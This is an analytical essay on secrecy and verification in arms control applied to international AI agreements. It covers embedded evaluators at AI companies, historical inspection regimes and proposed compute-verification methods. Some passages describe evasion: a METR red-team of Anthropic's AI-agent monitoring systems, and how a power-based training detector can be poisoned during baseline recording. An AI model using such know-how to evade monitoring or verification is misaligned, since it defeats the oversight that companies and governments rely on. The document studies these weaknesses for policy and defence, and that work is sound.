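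Thompson's rule would let a government keep its AI test questions secret, because legislators could debate that choice in public without seeing them. The unpublished American framework for testing AI models does not meet this standard, because the public can't see the general rules either.

The rule is harder to apply when the existence of a secret is itself sensitive. If Hughes had asked Congress in 1921 whether the government should read Japan's telegrams during the naval conference, Japan would have changed its codes. Congress could instead have debated whether the government should ever read foreign telegrams. But more general debates give the public less control over what officials do later, and Congress might have agreed without realising what it was agreeing to.

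The Korean War is a more awkward case, because the rival knew the secret but the public did not. Soviet pilots fought American pilots over Korea, and both governments kept it secret for decades. On Big Brains (2020), a University of Chicago podcast, Austin Carson describes this as tacit cooperation to limit the war. A public admission might have led to demands for revenge. The silence may have helped prevent a much larger war, but it also denied American voters an important fact about a war their country was fighting.

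Carson's conclusion is close to Thompson's. He thinks secrecy needs a strong justification, partly because exceptions to openness are hard to reverse, and that governments should release most secrets much sooner. The records of a peace negotiation might need protection for ten years if their release could restart the war, but many other documents would only embarrass a few diplomats for a few days. Earlier release would also give officials less time to hide abuses.

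### Outside assessors inside AI companies

In AI, private organisations have begun to do some of the work that Carnegie and Carson describe. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now had the employee-like access that Amodei had promised. The company compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

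OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

These rights matter more than the number of desks. A company that could veto a report would publish only the good news, and everyone would know it. Redaction is less damaging, but a company could still use it to remove the evidence for an unwelcome conclusion. Readers are better protected if the assessor can say that it disagrees with a redaction. Delay also does harm, because a warning about a model is much less useful after the company has released it.

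METR had already tried this kind of work on a smaller scale. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined the part of an Anthropic risk report on the chance that a model such as Claude Opus 4.6 could cause a catastrophe by automating research. According to the review, METR staff saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review, five passages that the company had removed from the public version of the report, and answers to more than two dozen questions. They tried to mark each point where private evidence had influenced their conclusions.

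METR also expected Anthropic to revise its public report in line with the updated review. It promised to review the report again if the published version differed in ways that changed METR's opinion. This guards against a company showing assessors one document and the public another.

Another METR project shows why some findings have to stay private. METR reports that a staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. The public benefits from knowing that an outsider found weaknesses, but the details would help an attacker, at least until Anthropic had fixed the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI similarly withheld the methods from their December 2026 warning about cryptography.

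Assessors do not fully solve the problem of trust, because the company decides whom to admit and could later end the arrangement. An assessor that wants to keep its access may hesitate to write a harsh report. Comparing assessors to bank examiners overstates their independence, since a bank cannot ask its examiner to leave. A law requiring embedded evaluators, as Amodei proposes, would remove some of this pressure.

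An American nonprofit such as METR is also unlikely to reassure Beijing about Anthropic, just as a Beijing institute would be unlikely to reassure Washington about a Chinese company. For now, embedded assessors mainly help companies persuade their own government, the public and perhaps allies. Reassuring a rival would require a body that both sides trusted, or methods such as managed access and zero-knowledge verification, which are meant to prove compliance without revealing anything else.

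### Unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts

In what diplomats call Track 2 talks, experts without official positions can discuss ideas that their governments are not ready to discuss. The Pugwash conferences did this during the Cold War, and several groups have tried it for AI. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security. In January 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in 2023.

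In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety and published a joint statement. One of its red lines was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The participants argued in private and published only what they agreed on.

Private talks suit this stage of a negotiation because participants can try out an idea without committing anyone to it. An American scientist can ask how China would react to a limit on training runs, and a Chinese scientist can answer without offering a concession. If the idea is poorly received, both governments can disown it. Each government can therefore learn something about the other's fallback positions without either stating its own in official messages.

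The same deniability makes the talks weak evidence of what either government wants. A participant may speak only for a university, or may repeat an official position while appearing to speak freely. Chinese experts with close ties to the state may know more about its thinking but may also report back everything they hear. Beijing faces the same uncertainty about American participants with government connections.

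In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Experts had discussed AI in nuclear command in unofficial talks before then, which may have helped. But neither president gave up much, since neither had an obvious wish to hand those decisions to a machine. Nobody has yet shown that unofficial talks can produce a limit that would require both countries to give up something they value.

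### Who gets in, and who gets left out

Confidential evidence gives power to the people who have it. Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that a government can still choose what to give an international body, and that nobody else will know what it withheld. A government has good reason to expose its enemies and protect its friends. The United States has given the IAEA more intelligence than any other member. According to the summary of Carnegie and Carson's book in *Briefly Noted*, this increased the scrutiny of countries such as Iran, while American allies such as Pakistan received less scrutiny.

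An AI inspectorate that depended on American intelligence would probably have the same bias. Even if it handled every tip honestly, it could still inspect mainly Chinese data centres because nobody had sent it tips about American ones. Regular inspections of every member would help, since they would not depend on what any one government chose to reveal.

Excluded states have noticed the problem. In 2012, Russia led perhaps a dozen countries in refusing to endorse further changes to how the IAEA looked for hidden nuclear activity, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2012) article. They were a small minority of IAEA members, but an AI agreement could not easily ignore a similar minority that included a country with many advanced chips.

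Trade disputes give outsiders a more concrete grievance. In *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* (2015), Kucik and Pelc studied trade in the products involved in every WTO dispute from 1995 to 2011. They argue that private negotiations make settlement easier but also let the two parties strike deals at other countries' expense. The parties' choices also strongly influence how adjudicators handle confidentiality, as Graham Cook of the WTO explains in *Confidentiality and Transparency in the WTO's Party-Centric Dispute Settlement System* (2018). Two AI powers might similarly agree in private on a limit that they had already passed but no one else had.

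Leaks are the other obvious danger. In November 2012 someone gave the Associated Press a graph that was said to show Iranian work on a nuclear explosion. Physicists soon found a basic error in it, which made outsiders wonder how good the rest of the secret evidence was. According to an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment (2012), the IAEA now depended so much on information from others that careless handling could seriously damage its credibility.

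Security doesn't have to be perfect, though. An official at one international organisation told Carnegie and Carson that members expected a few states with skilled hackers to get into some of its systems. Members still used those systems because they kept everyone else out. This is less reassuring for AI, because the states with skilled hackers include the rivals that matter most.

The possibility of a leak can also make a private message less believable, even if no leak happens. Farrell and Gibbons did not study this, but their arithmetic can be applied to it. In the case of intense rivalry, a government gains 3 by admitting to its ally that a method is safe, but loses 5 if the message reaches the rival and the rival believes it. If the government thinks the chance of a leak is above 60 percent, lying to its ally is the better choice, and an ally who knows this should stop believing the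 message.

METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a spy at METR might learn the secrets of two leading companies. Using separate assessors would limit the damage but make the companies harder to compare. An international body would face a similar choice. Letting more countries see the evidence would make its conclusions easier to trust, but would also create more places from which the evidence could leak.

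## Whether compliance can be checked without exposing other secrets

Even an inspectorate that never leaked would need access to what it inspects. Inspectors counting missiles at a base also learn how its guards work and which other weapons are kept there. The host government also has to ask whom the inspectors really work for.

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main obstacle to limiting weapons. They think enough inspection would remove the fear of secret cheating, which most scholars had blamed, and make trust unnecessary. In their view, scholars need to explain why states so rarely let each other inspect.

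### The least and the most an inspector should see

In their model, one state (the arming state) could secretly build a weapon, and another (the monitor) wants to prevent that. In each period the monitor either offers to divide something they both want, such as influence over a region, or starts a conflict, which could range from sanctions or an arms race to an invasion. The arming state decides whether to admit inspectors, whether to accept the offer, and whether to try to build the weapon.

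An attempt to arm costs money and may fail. If it succeeds, everyone finds out, and the arming state can demand a larger share from then on. If it fails, the monitor may still detect it, and is more likely to when inspectors are present.

Under a deal, the state that could arm builds no weapons, and the monitor offers it a better share than it would get without the deal. The monitor can offer more because neither side spends resources on arming or fighting. If the monitor catches the other state cheating, it stops making these generous offers.

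An example with invented numbers shows how much detection this requires. Suppose the benefits in dispute are worth 1 per period and each state values the next period at 90 percent of this one, so the whole future is worth 10. An attempt to build the weapon costs 0.1 and succeeds 10 percent of the time. The arming state's future would be worth 7 if it succeeded and 3 if it were punished. The deal saves 0.5 in total.

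If the arming state cheats, it has a 10 percent chance of ending up 4 better off, one period later, than if it were punished. That chance is worth 0.9 × 0.1 × 4, or 0.36, and subtracting the cost of arming leaves 0.26. But the state risks losing its reward for complying, which can be at most the 0.5 that the deal saves. It loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapon ends the deal, or if the attempt fails and the monitor notices. If the monitor detects a failed attempt with probability *d*, the expected loss with the full 0.5 reward is 0.9 × 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.9*d*), or 0.045 + 0.405*d*. This reaches 0.26 when *d* is about 0.53, so inspectors who would catch just over half of failed attempts are good enough to deter cheating.

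There is also a limit to how much inspections can reveal, because the monitor may learn so much about the arming state's defences that it would rather attack than keep the deal. In this example, the arming state could always expel the inspectors and start building, which would be worth about 3.3 to it. That leaves at most 6.7 for the monitor. If conflict was worth 6.5 to the monitor before the inspections, they can raise that value by only about 0.2 before the deal collapses.

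How soon that happens depends on what the inspectors happen to see. Assume that the monitor becomes too tempted once inspections are thorough enough to detect 70 percent of failed attempts. Any level between 53 and 70 percent would then support a deal. But if the temptation becomes too strong at 40 percent, no level works. Inspections that the arming state could safely accept would miss too much cheating, and stricter ones would invite an attack. (In the full model, openness also shifts the minimum a little by changing what punishment is worth. The example ignores this.)

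If a monitor's own satellites and spies can already detect 53 percent of attempts, it needs no inspectors, so the maximum does not matter. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect agreements on weapons that rivals can watch from outside or that inspectors can check without seeing much else.

Real governments can only guess at either limit. This makes the theory hard to test, since a government that dislikes a deal for other reasons can always say that inspections would be too dangerous.

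### Saddam Hussein's palaces

After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors went to Iraq to find and destroy its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. It continued to obstruct the inspectors, but almost entirely at sites connected with Saddam Hussein's own security, according to research by Gregory Koblentz that Coe and Vaynman rely on.

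The Iraqi agency that had hidden the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and he lived in palaces big enough to contain a laboratory. Inspectors could hardly check the agency or the palaces without learning how an attacker could reach him.

Saddam had good reason to worry about this, because the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. The CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people planning a coup. On captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials mostly took his resistance as a sign that he still had weapons.

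Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off Iraq would have accepted the strictest inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. That seems too confident. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and visited the palaces. In January their leader, Hans Blix, reported that Iraq had let them into every site they asked to see, nearly always promptly, though he doubted it had genuinely accepted disarmament. The United States invaded two months later. By then it may no longer have believed that any inspection could clear Iraq, or it may have wanted Saddam gone whatever the inspectors found.

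The case is better evidence that spying through inspectors does lasting damage. Any government now considering whether to admit inspectors, including to its data centres, knows that the CIA has used inspectors to spy before.

### From battleships to missile factories

The Washington conference of 1921–22 limited battleships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in plain view, and the British Admiralty expected that it would soon hear about any new one.

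The great powers also discussed limits on armies and air forces, but a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, so France wanted inspections. Britain refused them, partly because they would have shown how little ammunition and equipment it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called "the bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in the Locarno Treaty of 1925 to help defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that the French would stop believing the promise if they saw the stores. Britain's wish to hide this weakness from France helped block a deal.

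Coe and Vaynman argue that strict inspections could have worked, since British and French officials thought Allied supervision of Germany after 1919 had worked. Those officials were partly mistaken, because from 1925 German pilots trained at a secret airfield at Lipetsk, in the Soviet Union, where Allied inspectors could not go.

In 1964 the United States proposed to freeze the numbers of American and Soviet missiles and bombers and verify the freeze through inspections. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections. Coe and Vaynman found that American officials privately had doubts about inspections too, because Soviet inspectors might have learned about American warheads. Eight years later the two countries signed the SALT I agreements, which limited long-range missiles without on-site inspections.

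Coe and Vaynman argue that satellites had improved enough to replace inspectors. Satellites could photograph silos and submarines but could not reliably count missiles, so the negotiators limited silos and submarine launchers instead. This still required some cooperation, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its weapons from them.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains SALT differently, although Vaynman is an author of both papers. American intelligence had identified the main Soviet space facilities by 1962, but the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch pads for space flights and for missiles. By the late 1960s it was putting its missiles in underground silos while space rockets still took off from large, well-known sites, so the two were easy to tell apart. The 1964 freeze would also have left the Soviet Union far behind in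 numbers, which was reason enough to reject it. Because the two negotiations differed in at least three ways, comparing them cannot show how much the satellites mattered.

The talks on intermediate-range missiles are a better test because inspectors were needed. These missiles travelled on trucks, which could move at night and hide from satellites. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time. Critics in Washington later called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal, since Soviet inspectors could have demanded to see a Kellogg's cereal factory. American officials came to see that they could not accept such inspections themselves, and the CIA recommended no inspections at all.

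In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans proposed to watch the gates of a single Soviet factory that had made the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and also made the SS-25, which it would allow. The two missiles had the same first stage, and an inspector who opened every canister would have learned a lot about the SS-25. So American engineers built an X-ray scanner that measured only enough of the second stage to tell which missile was inside. The Soviets later complained that the scanner's images were a few centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

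Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about inspections. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, warned that foreign inspectors would see the disorder of Soviet divisions in Europe, "all that shame". His political colleagues outvoted him. They had decided that the armed forces were mainly hiding waste and incompetence, which would be embarrassing to reveal but not dangerous.

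The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in December 1987. Coe and Vaynman see this as proof that a deal becomes possible when both sides judge the trade-off to be mild. The scanner is evidence for their view, because it reduced what inspectors could learn. The change in Moscow is weaker evidence, because Mikhail Gorbachev wanted agreements with the United States for many reasons, and a leader who wants a deal will probably find its risks easier to accept.

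The inspections ended in 2001, as scheduled under the treaty. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, but it did not publicly identify the missile until 2017, and it left the treaty in 2019. American intelligence had found the violation without inspectors, but the United States then faced the disclosure dilemma, because proving the violation could expose how it had been found.

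Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, adjusted for inflation. That figure includes everything spent in those rivalries, much of which would have continued under any realistic treaty, so it doesn't measure the cost of the trade-off. They also chose the three settings themselves. They infer only that the trade-off is common enough to explain a substantial portion of failures to control arms, and even that inference depends on their reading of what blocked each negotiation.

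### Showing inspectors less

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, applies the idea behind the X-ray scanner to whole buildings. Any member can demand an inspection of any site, declared or not, in another member's territory. When U.S. agencies debated such inspections in 1984, the Defense Department supported unimpeded access to all military and government sites. The State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies objected that the United States would have to open secret facilities that had nothing to do with chemical weapons.

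The convention addresses this through managed access, which lets the host cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and log off computers. The host can also let inspectors pick some rooms at random instead of seeing them all, and restrict laboratory tests to checking whether a sample contains a relevant chemical. If it keeps something hidden, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying. It can take up to 108 hours to let the team into the site, while inspectors watch the exits.

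Inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to declared sites under the convention, which shows that regular inspection can coexist with military and commercial secrets. But in the convention's first 25 years no member demanded a challenge inspection of a suspected site, even though some openly accused others of cheating, so managed access has never been tested in the situation it was designed for. When the United States rejected the biological weapons protocol in 2001, it did not think similar protections would be enough for germ laboratories.

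New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads from 2011. Twice a year, each gave the other a list of its missiles, bombers and launchers, with an identifying number for each missile and bomber. Each could also make up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile and the hosts opened its nose to show the warheads under covers. The inspectors counted the covered objects and checked the total against the number the hosts had declared. They learned how many warheads the missile carried but not what the warheads looked like.

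This worked for nine years. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022, after it invaded Ukraine. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, complaining that the West had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and now wanted to inspect them. The inspection rules hadn't changed, but the information had become more dangerous to give away. A technique that protects secrets well enough in peacetime may not do so once the monitor is helping the host's enemy.

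The United States responded by withholding its own data. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, which ended the limits, the right to inspect, the duty to exchange data and the promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. Inspectors had already been absent for almost six years.

Inspectors who only count covered objects can be fooled, because a cover can hide a fake. If a treaty required countries to dismantle warheads, inspectors would need to confirm that each one was real, but the measurements that prove this can also reveal its design. Zero-knowledge verification is meant to solve this problem. Computer scientists invented zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s to show that a mathematical statement is true without revealing why. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version for warheads.

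Their method compares a warhead with a reference that both sides accept as real, such as one inspectors have picked at random from a deployed missile. A beam of neutrons passes through each object into a set of detectors. Suppose that 300 neutrons should register at a certain spot behind a real warhead. The host secretly preloads the detector there with 700 counts, so that a real warhead brings the total to 1,000. The host preloads the other detectors so that their totals also come to 1,000. With a real warhead, the inspector sees a uniform result and learns nothing about the design. If a fake lets through 500 neutrons at that spot, the total is 1,200 and the inspector knows that something is wrong.

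The host might try to preload a detector to suit a fake warhead. To guard against this, the inspector chooses at random which detector to use on the reference warhead and which to use on the one being inspected. A cheating host has a one in two chance of escaping detection in each round, and about a 3 percent chance of escaping it through five rounds.

Experiments have shown that the principle works. In 2016 Glaser, Goldston and two colleagues used this technique to tell apart arrangements of small steel and aluminium cubes. In 2018 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a related gamma-ray technique to distinguish stand-ins for genuine warheads from hoaxes. No treaty has yet used either method. Both also depend on the reference being genuine, which no comparison can prove.

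### Is AI too widely used to inspect?

Warheads at least have few civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, and asked how easy it was to tell the military version of each from the civilian one and how widely armies and economies used the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely if the two versions look alike, and they will see many other things while they look if the technology is widely used.

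| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since about 1970. Limits are easiest to agree. | Warships and armoured vehicles. Limits are possible if monitors watch from outside or see little. |
| **Military version hard to recognise** | Uranium enrichment and other nuclear technology. States accept close inspection. | Drones, cyber weapons and recent space technology. Limits almost always fail. |

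A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside to check which it is doing. But they learn little there about the country's tanks and aircraft, and most governments have accepted the visits.

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner of the table the dead zone. The only treaty they found there, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no inspections. They expect AI to fall there too. The same kind of model might plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army, and an inspector might have to read its code to find out which. Both the supermarket and the army would be reluctant to allow that. Vaynman and Volpe therefore suggest rules about behaviour that other countries can observe without inspecting computers, such as a ban on using AI for certain attacks.

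They accept that such rules catch a violation only after the damage is done. That delay may be tolerable for a cyberattack, but it makes the rules little use against a system that nobody can switch off. Their conclusion about AI is also a forecast, since AI was not one of the 24 technologies they studied. They placed only five of those 24 in the dead zone.

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman agree that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, but think that an attempt to build superintelligence would be easier to monitor. With present methods, it would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see. Because superintelligence does not exist yet, no bank or army depends on it. Governments could protect most of their other secrets by keeping military computers out of the buildings where companies train their largest models.

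They also think verification can be far from perfect and still be enough, because winning a race to superintelligence could lead to war, a loss of control or the end of democracy at home. Suppose each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Each country should then hold back if it thinks there is at least a one in nine chance that the other is too.

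This depends heavily on the assumption that winning alone would be nearly as bad as a race. A government that thought it could control superintelligence might value a lone victory at 9. It would then hold back only if it thought the other government was at least 50 percent likely to do the same. Verification would have to be strictest for the governments most confident of that control, which are also the most likely to race.

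Satellite images of a data centre do not show what its computers are doing. American officials had the same difficulty with nuclear plants in 1967, when one wrote that intelligence could often locate the plants but that what went on inside was "usually impossible to determine without inspection." Katzke and Futerman also admit that their case would weaken if companies learned to spread training over many sites or to train powerful models with much less computing power.

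A treaty can be easier to check if it limits something that inspectors can measure. SALT's negotiators chose to limit missile silos because satellites could count them. Scher and colleagues propose limiting the number of operations in a training run, which inspectors could in principle estimate without knowing what the model was for. That number is a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, and it becomes less reliable as training methods improve.

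### What researchers have built for AI

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how a country uses its AI chips. Three rely on technology: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others rely on national intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews with staff. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify an agreement with these methods without exposing their models. But they add that many of the devices do not exist yet, and that cheats could probably evade the technical methods until research advances.

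Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a power sensor in the laboratory by clamping a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recording 23.4 hours of current. The operator had declared that the chip would only sit idle or run a finished model (inference). A program learned what the current looked like during the declared work and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden between periods of inference, with a typical delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

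The program was built without examples of training, which makes it harder to fool with a new disguise. Kimpson describes two earlier experiments in 2026 with programs that had learned from such examples. Those programs identified training with 97 or 98 percent accuracy in ordinary tests, but one of them detected only 43 percent of it under a disguise that was not in its examples.

The weak point is the recording of permitted work. If an operator runs a little training while inspectors make that recording, the monitor learns to accept it. In one test, 90 seconds of training in about half an hour of recordings was enough to make the monitor miss one kind of hidden training, with no sign that anything was wrong. The experiment used a single chip and a very small model, and the operator did not adapt to the monitor.

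A power sensor may reveal more than inspectors need to know. Researchers have used power measurements to identify programs on supercomputers, so a recording might show a rival which kind of model a company is running or how busy its computers are. Kimpson set out to measure detection rather than the leakage of other secrets, so someone would have to test for leakage before a government let a rival attach such a sensor.

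*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a simpler check that would reveal less. An auditor sends puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with undeclared work. The auditor learns whether the chip is busy but not what it is computing, so the auditor would need the operator's usage reports to tell whether the work was allowed.

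In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) design a device for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It would compute a hash, or short fingerprint, of all the data that passed through. Anyone who has the data can recompute the hash, but nobody can feasibly recover the data from it.

Inspectors would receive only the hashes. Later they could pick some hashes at random and ask the operator to send the original data to a secure facility, which would check the data without showing it to the inspectors. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record. The operator could watch the line to the inspectors to confirm that only hashes left the building.

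This is the closest AI equivalent to the covers on New START's warheads, but it is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device would make it hard to get the results of secret training out of the building, provided someone made sure there were no hidden cables, but it would not directly stop the training. They leave work on the secure facility to other researchers.

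A zero-knowledge proof could in principle show that a company had run the model it declared, without revealing the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) identifies the amount of computation these proofs require as the main problem. Its alternatives include secure enclaves, protected areas of a chip that even the chip's owner cannot read. Enclaves are fast, but everyone has to trust the company that made the chip. Under a treaty between the United States and China, China would often have to trust an American company.

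Some commercial chips, including Nvidia's H100, already have enclaves. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research that found enclaves could not yet protect work spread across several AI chips, which is how large models are trained. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation of chips would fix this.

Repeating a sample of the work may be cheaper. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents a system that lets customers of an AI company check its training by recomputing randomly chosen pieces inside secure enclaves. The system runs on ordinary equipment, but it has to accept small discrepancies because different chips round numbers slightly differently. A government trying to hide something would have more reason than a company to exploit that tolerance.

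Verification is harder for inference than for training, because a finished model can run anywhere that has a copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping each model in a few data centres, with security that is strong enough to stop even the best spies but that another country can still verify. Building that could take many years. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would start with a cruder kind of inspection, which exposes the most information. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips while engineers developed tamper-resistant controls.

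The methods that depend on people could start sooner. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews relatively simple because both have precedents and need little new technology. But an engineer who could report a secret training run probably also knows how the company builds its models. Baker and colleagues therefore have in mind private reports about a narrow set of violations. This would limit what an honest whistleblower reveals, but not what a spy could learn by posing as an interviewer.

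Sensors and hashes also work only in buildings that inspectors know about. If a cheat is equally likely to use a declared data centre or a hidden one, even perfect monitoring of the declared sites would catch it only half the time, just short of the 53 percent needed in the earlier example. Evidence of hidden sites would have to come from satellites, informants and intercepted messages, and a government can seldom show such evidence to the people it wants to convince.

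## Whether allies and the public act on claims they cannot check

A government that cannot show its evidence can still ask others to trust its claims. How much evidence they need depends partly on what it asks them to do. An ally might draft a sanctions plan based on a rumour, but it will want to be nearly certain before it joins a war.

Suppose an ally thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a rival is secretly training a banned AI system, and the United States then announces that it is. The ally expects American officials to make such an announcement 90 percent of the time if the claim is true and 10 percent of the time if it is false, whether through error or deceit. It should then raise its estimate to about 79 percent. If past mistakes lead the ally to put the second figure at 40 percent instead of 10, the same announcement should raise its estimate only to about 49 percent. The ally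 might then draft sanctions but not impose them.

### The photographs of Cuba

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in western Cuba. President Kennedy announced the discovery on television eight days later, after sending envoys with photographs to several allied leaders. By most accounts, President Charles de Gaulle of France told the envoy that he would take Kennedy's word for it, and looked at the pictures only afterwards.

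Other allies wanted more evidence. Prime Minister John Diefenbaker of Canada had also received a briefing, but he suggested in Parliament that evening that a group of non-aligned countries inspect Cuba to establish the facts. Some British newspapers also doubted the story until American officials released photographs to the press.

On 25 October the American ambassador to the United Nations, Adlai Stevenson, showed enlarged photographs to the Security Council. His Soviet counterpart, Valerian Zorin, reminded the Council that Stevenson had shown it false pictures before. In April 1961 Stevenson had displayed a photograph of a bomber that he believed a Cuban defector had flown. The CIA had painted the plane in Cuban colours to hide its part in the Bay of Pigs invasion.

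Stevenson's new photographs persuaded most people despite that record. They showed recognisable equipment at places he could name, so the Soviet Union could have discredited them by letting neutral inspectors visit. But the photographs can't account for all the support Kennedy received, because the Organization of American States had endorsed his naval blockade two days before Stevenson presented them.

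Analysts could identify the missiles in the photographs quickly partly because they had Soviet manuals from Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence spying for Britain and the United States. Stevenson did not need to mention Penkovsky, because the photographs made sense without him. Soviet officers arrested Penkovsky on the day of Kennedy's speech, but they had already been watching him for months.

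The pictures also revealed little about American methods, since the Soviet Union had shot down a U-2 in 1960 and knew what the planes were for. A government that wants to expose a secret AI project will rarely have evidence that is both convincing and safe to release, because a picture of a data centre does not show what its computers are doing.

### Powell's speech on Iraq

Secretary of State Colin Powell brought much more material to the Security Council on 5 February 2003. He played recordings of intercepted conversations and showed satellite images and drawings of lorries he described as mobile germ-weapon factories. He said "solid sources" supported every statement.

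His listeners could hardly check this evidence. The satellite images showed bunkers and vehicles, and only American analysts could explain why these were suspicious. The drawings rested mainly on the account of an Iraqi defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball, whom the CIA had not questioned directly. Some German and American intelligence officers already distrusted him. Powell acknowledged a dispute over whether Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, but he did not mention the doubts about Curveball. He later said nobody had told him about them. Curveball eventually admitted he had made the story up.

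The United States could hide its human source in 1962 without weakening its case. But its 2003 claims about the mobile factories rested on a hidden source, and the secrecy that protected him also kept outsiders from discovering that he was lying.

The speech changed relatively few minds despite its fame. In Gallup's polls, American support for an invasion rose from 58 percent just before the speech to 63 percent just after. The British and Spanish governments already supported Washington and continued to. France, Germany and Russia wanted to give the UN inspectors in Iraq more time, and the United States never obtained a UN resolution explicitly authorising the war. After the invasion, American searchers found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

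The damage to trust lasted longer. In a March 2004 Pew poll, most people in France and Germany thought that American and British leaders had lied about Iraq's weapons. In August 2013 the British government published its intelligence assessment that the Syrian government had probably killed hundreds of people with chemical weapons near Damascus. Prime Minister David Cameron told Parliament that Iraq had "well and truly poisoned" public opinion, and MPs voted against military action by 285 to 272. UN inspectors soon confirmed that someone had used the nerve agent sarin. The vote was close, though, and some MPs who believed the assessment did not want another war in the Middle East.

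Allies were readier to act when Britain asked for less. In March 2018 it accused Russia of poisoning Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Salisbury, and shared some of its intelligence with friendly governments. More than twenty countries expelled Russian diplomats within the month, before international inspectors had confirmed which poison was used. Their governments knew that expelling diplomats would do fairly little harm if Britain was wrong.

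### What Washington and London released about Ukraine

By October 2021 American intelligence agencies had concluded that Russia was preparing a large invasion of Ukraine. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a study for the US Army War College, describes what the Biden administration did with this information until it left office. According to Jones, most senior intelligence officials and military officers thought the president had to decide personally whether to share it.

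President Biden began with allies, telling the leaders of Britain, France and Germany about the Russian plans at a summit in Rome at the end of October. In November Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, briefed NATO ambassadors in Brussels. William Burns, the director of the CIA, flew to Moscow to warn the Russian government that Washington knew what it was planning. In January Burns told President Volodymyr Zelensky in Kyiv that Russian troops meant to seize Hostomel airport, just outside the city, a detail the United States did not publish.

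The public releases began in December. The third column below is a judgement of how well an ordinary reader or a foreign government without spies in Moscow could test each claim.

| Date | What officials made public | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2021 | American officials told *The Washington Post* that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops | The troops already near the border, using commercial satellite images |
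| 14 January 2022 | The United States said Russia had sent saboteurs to stage an attack on its own proxies in eastern Ukraine | Nothing |
| 22 January | Britain said Moscow was considering a former Ukrainian MP, Yevhen Murayev, as head of a puppet government | Nothing, and Murayev denied it |
| 3 February | The United States described a plan for a fake video of a Ukrainian attack, with corpses and actors | Nothing |
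| 11 February | The White House warned that an invasion could begin before the Winter Olympics ended on 20 February | Only the outcome |
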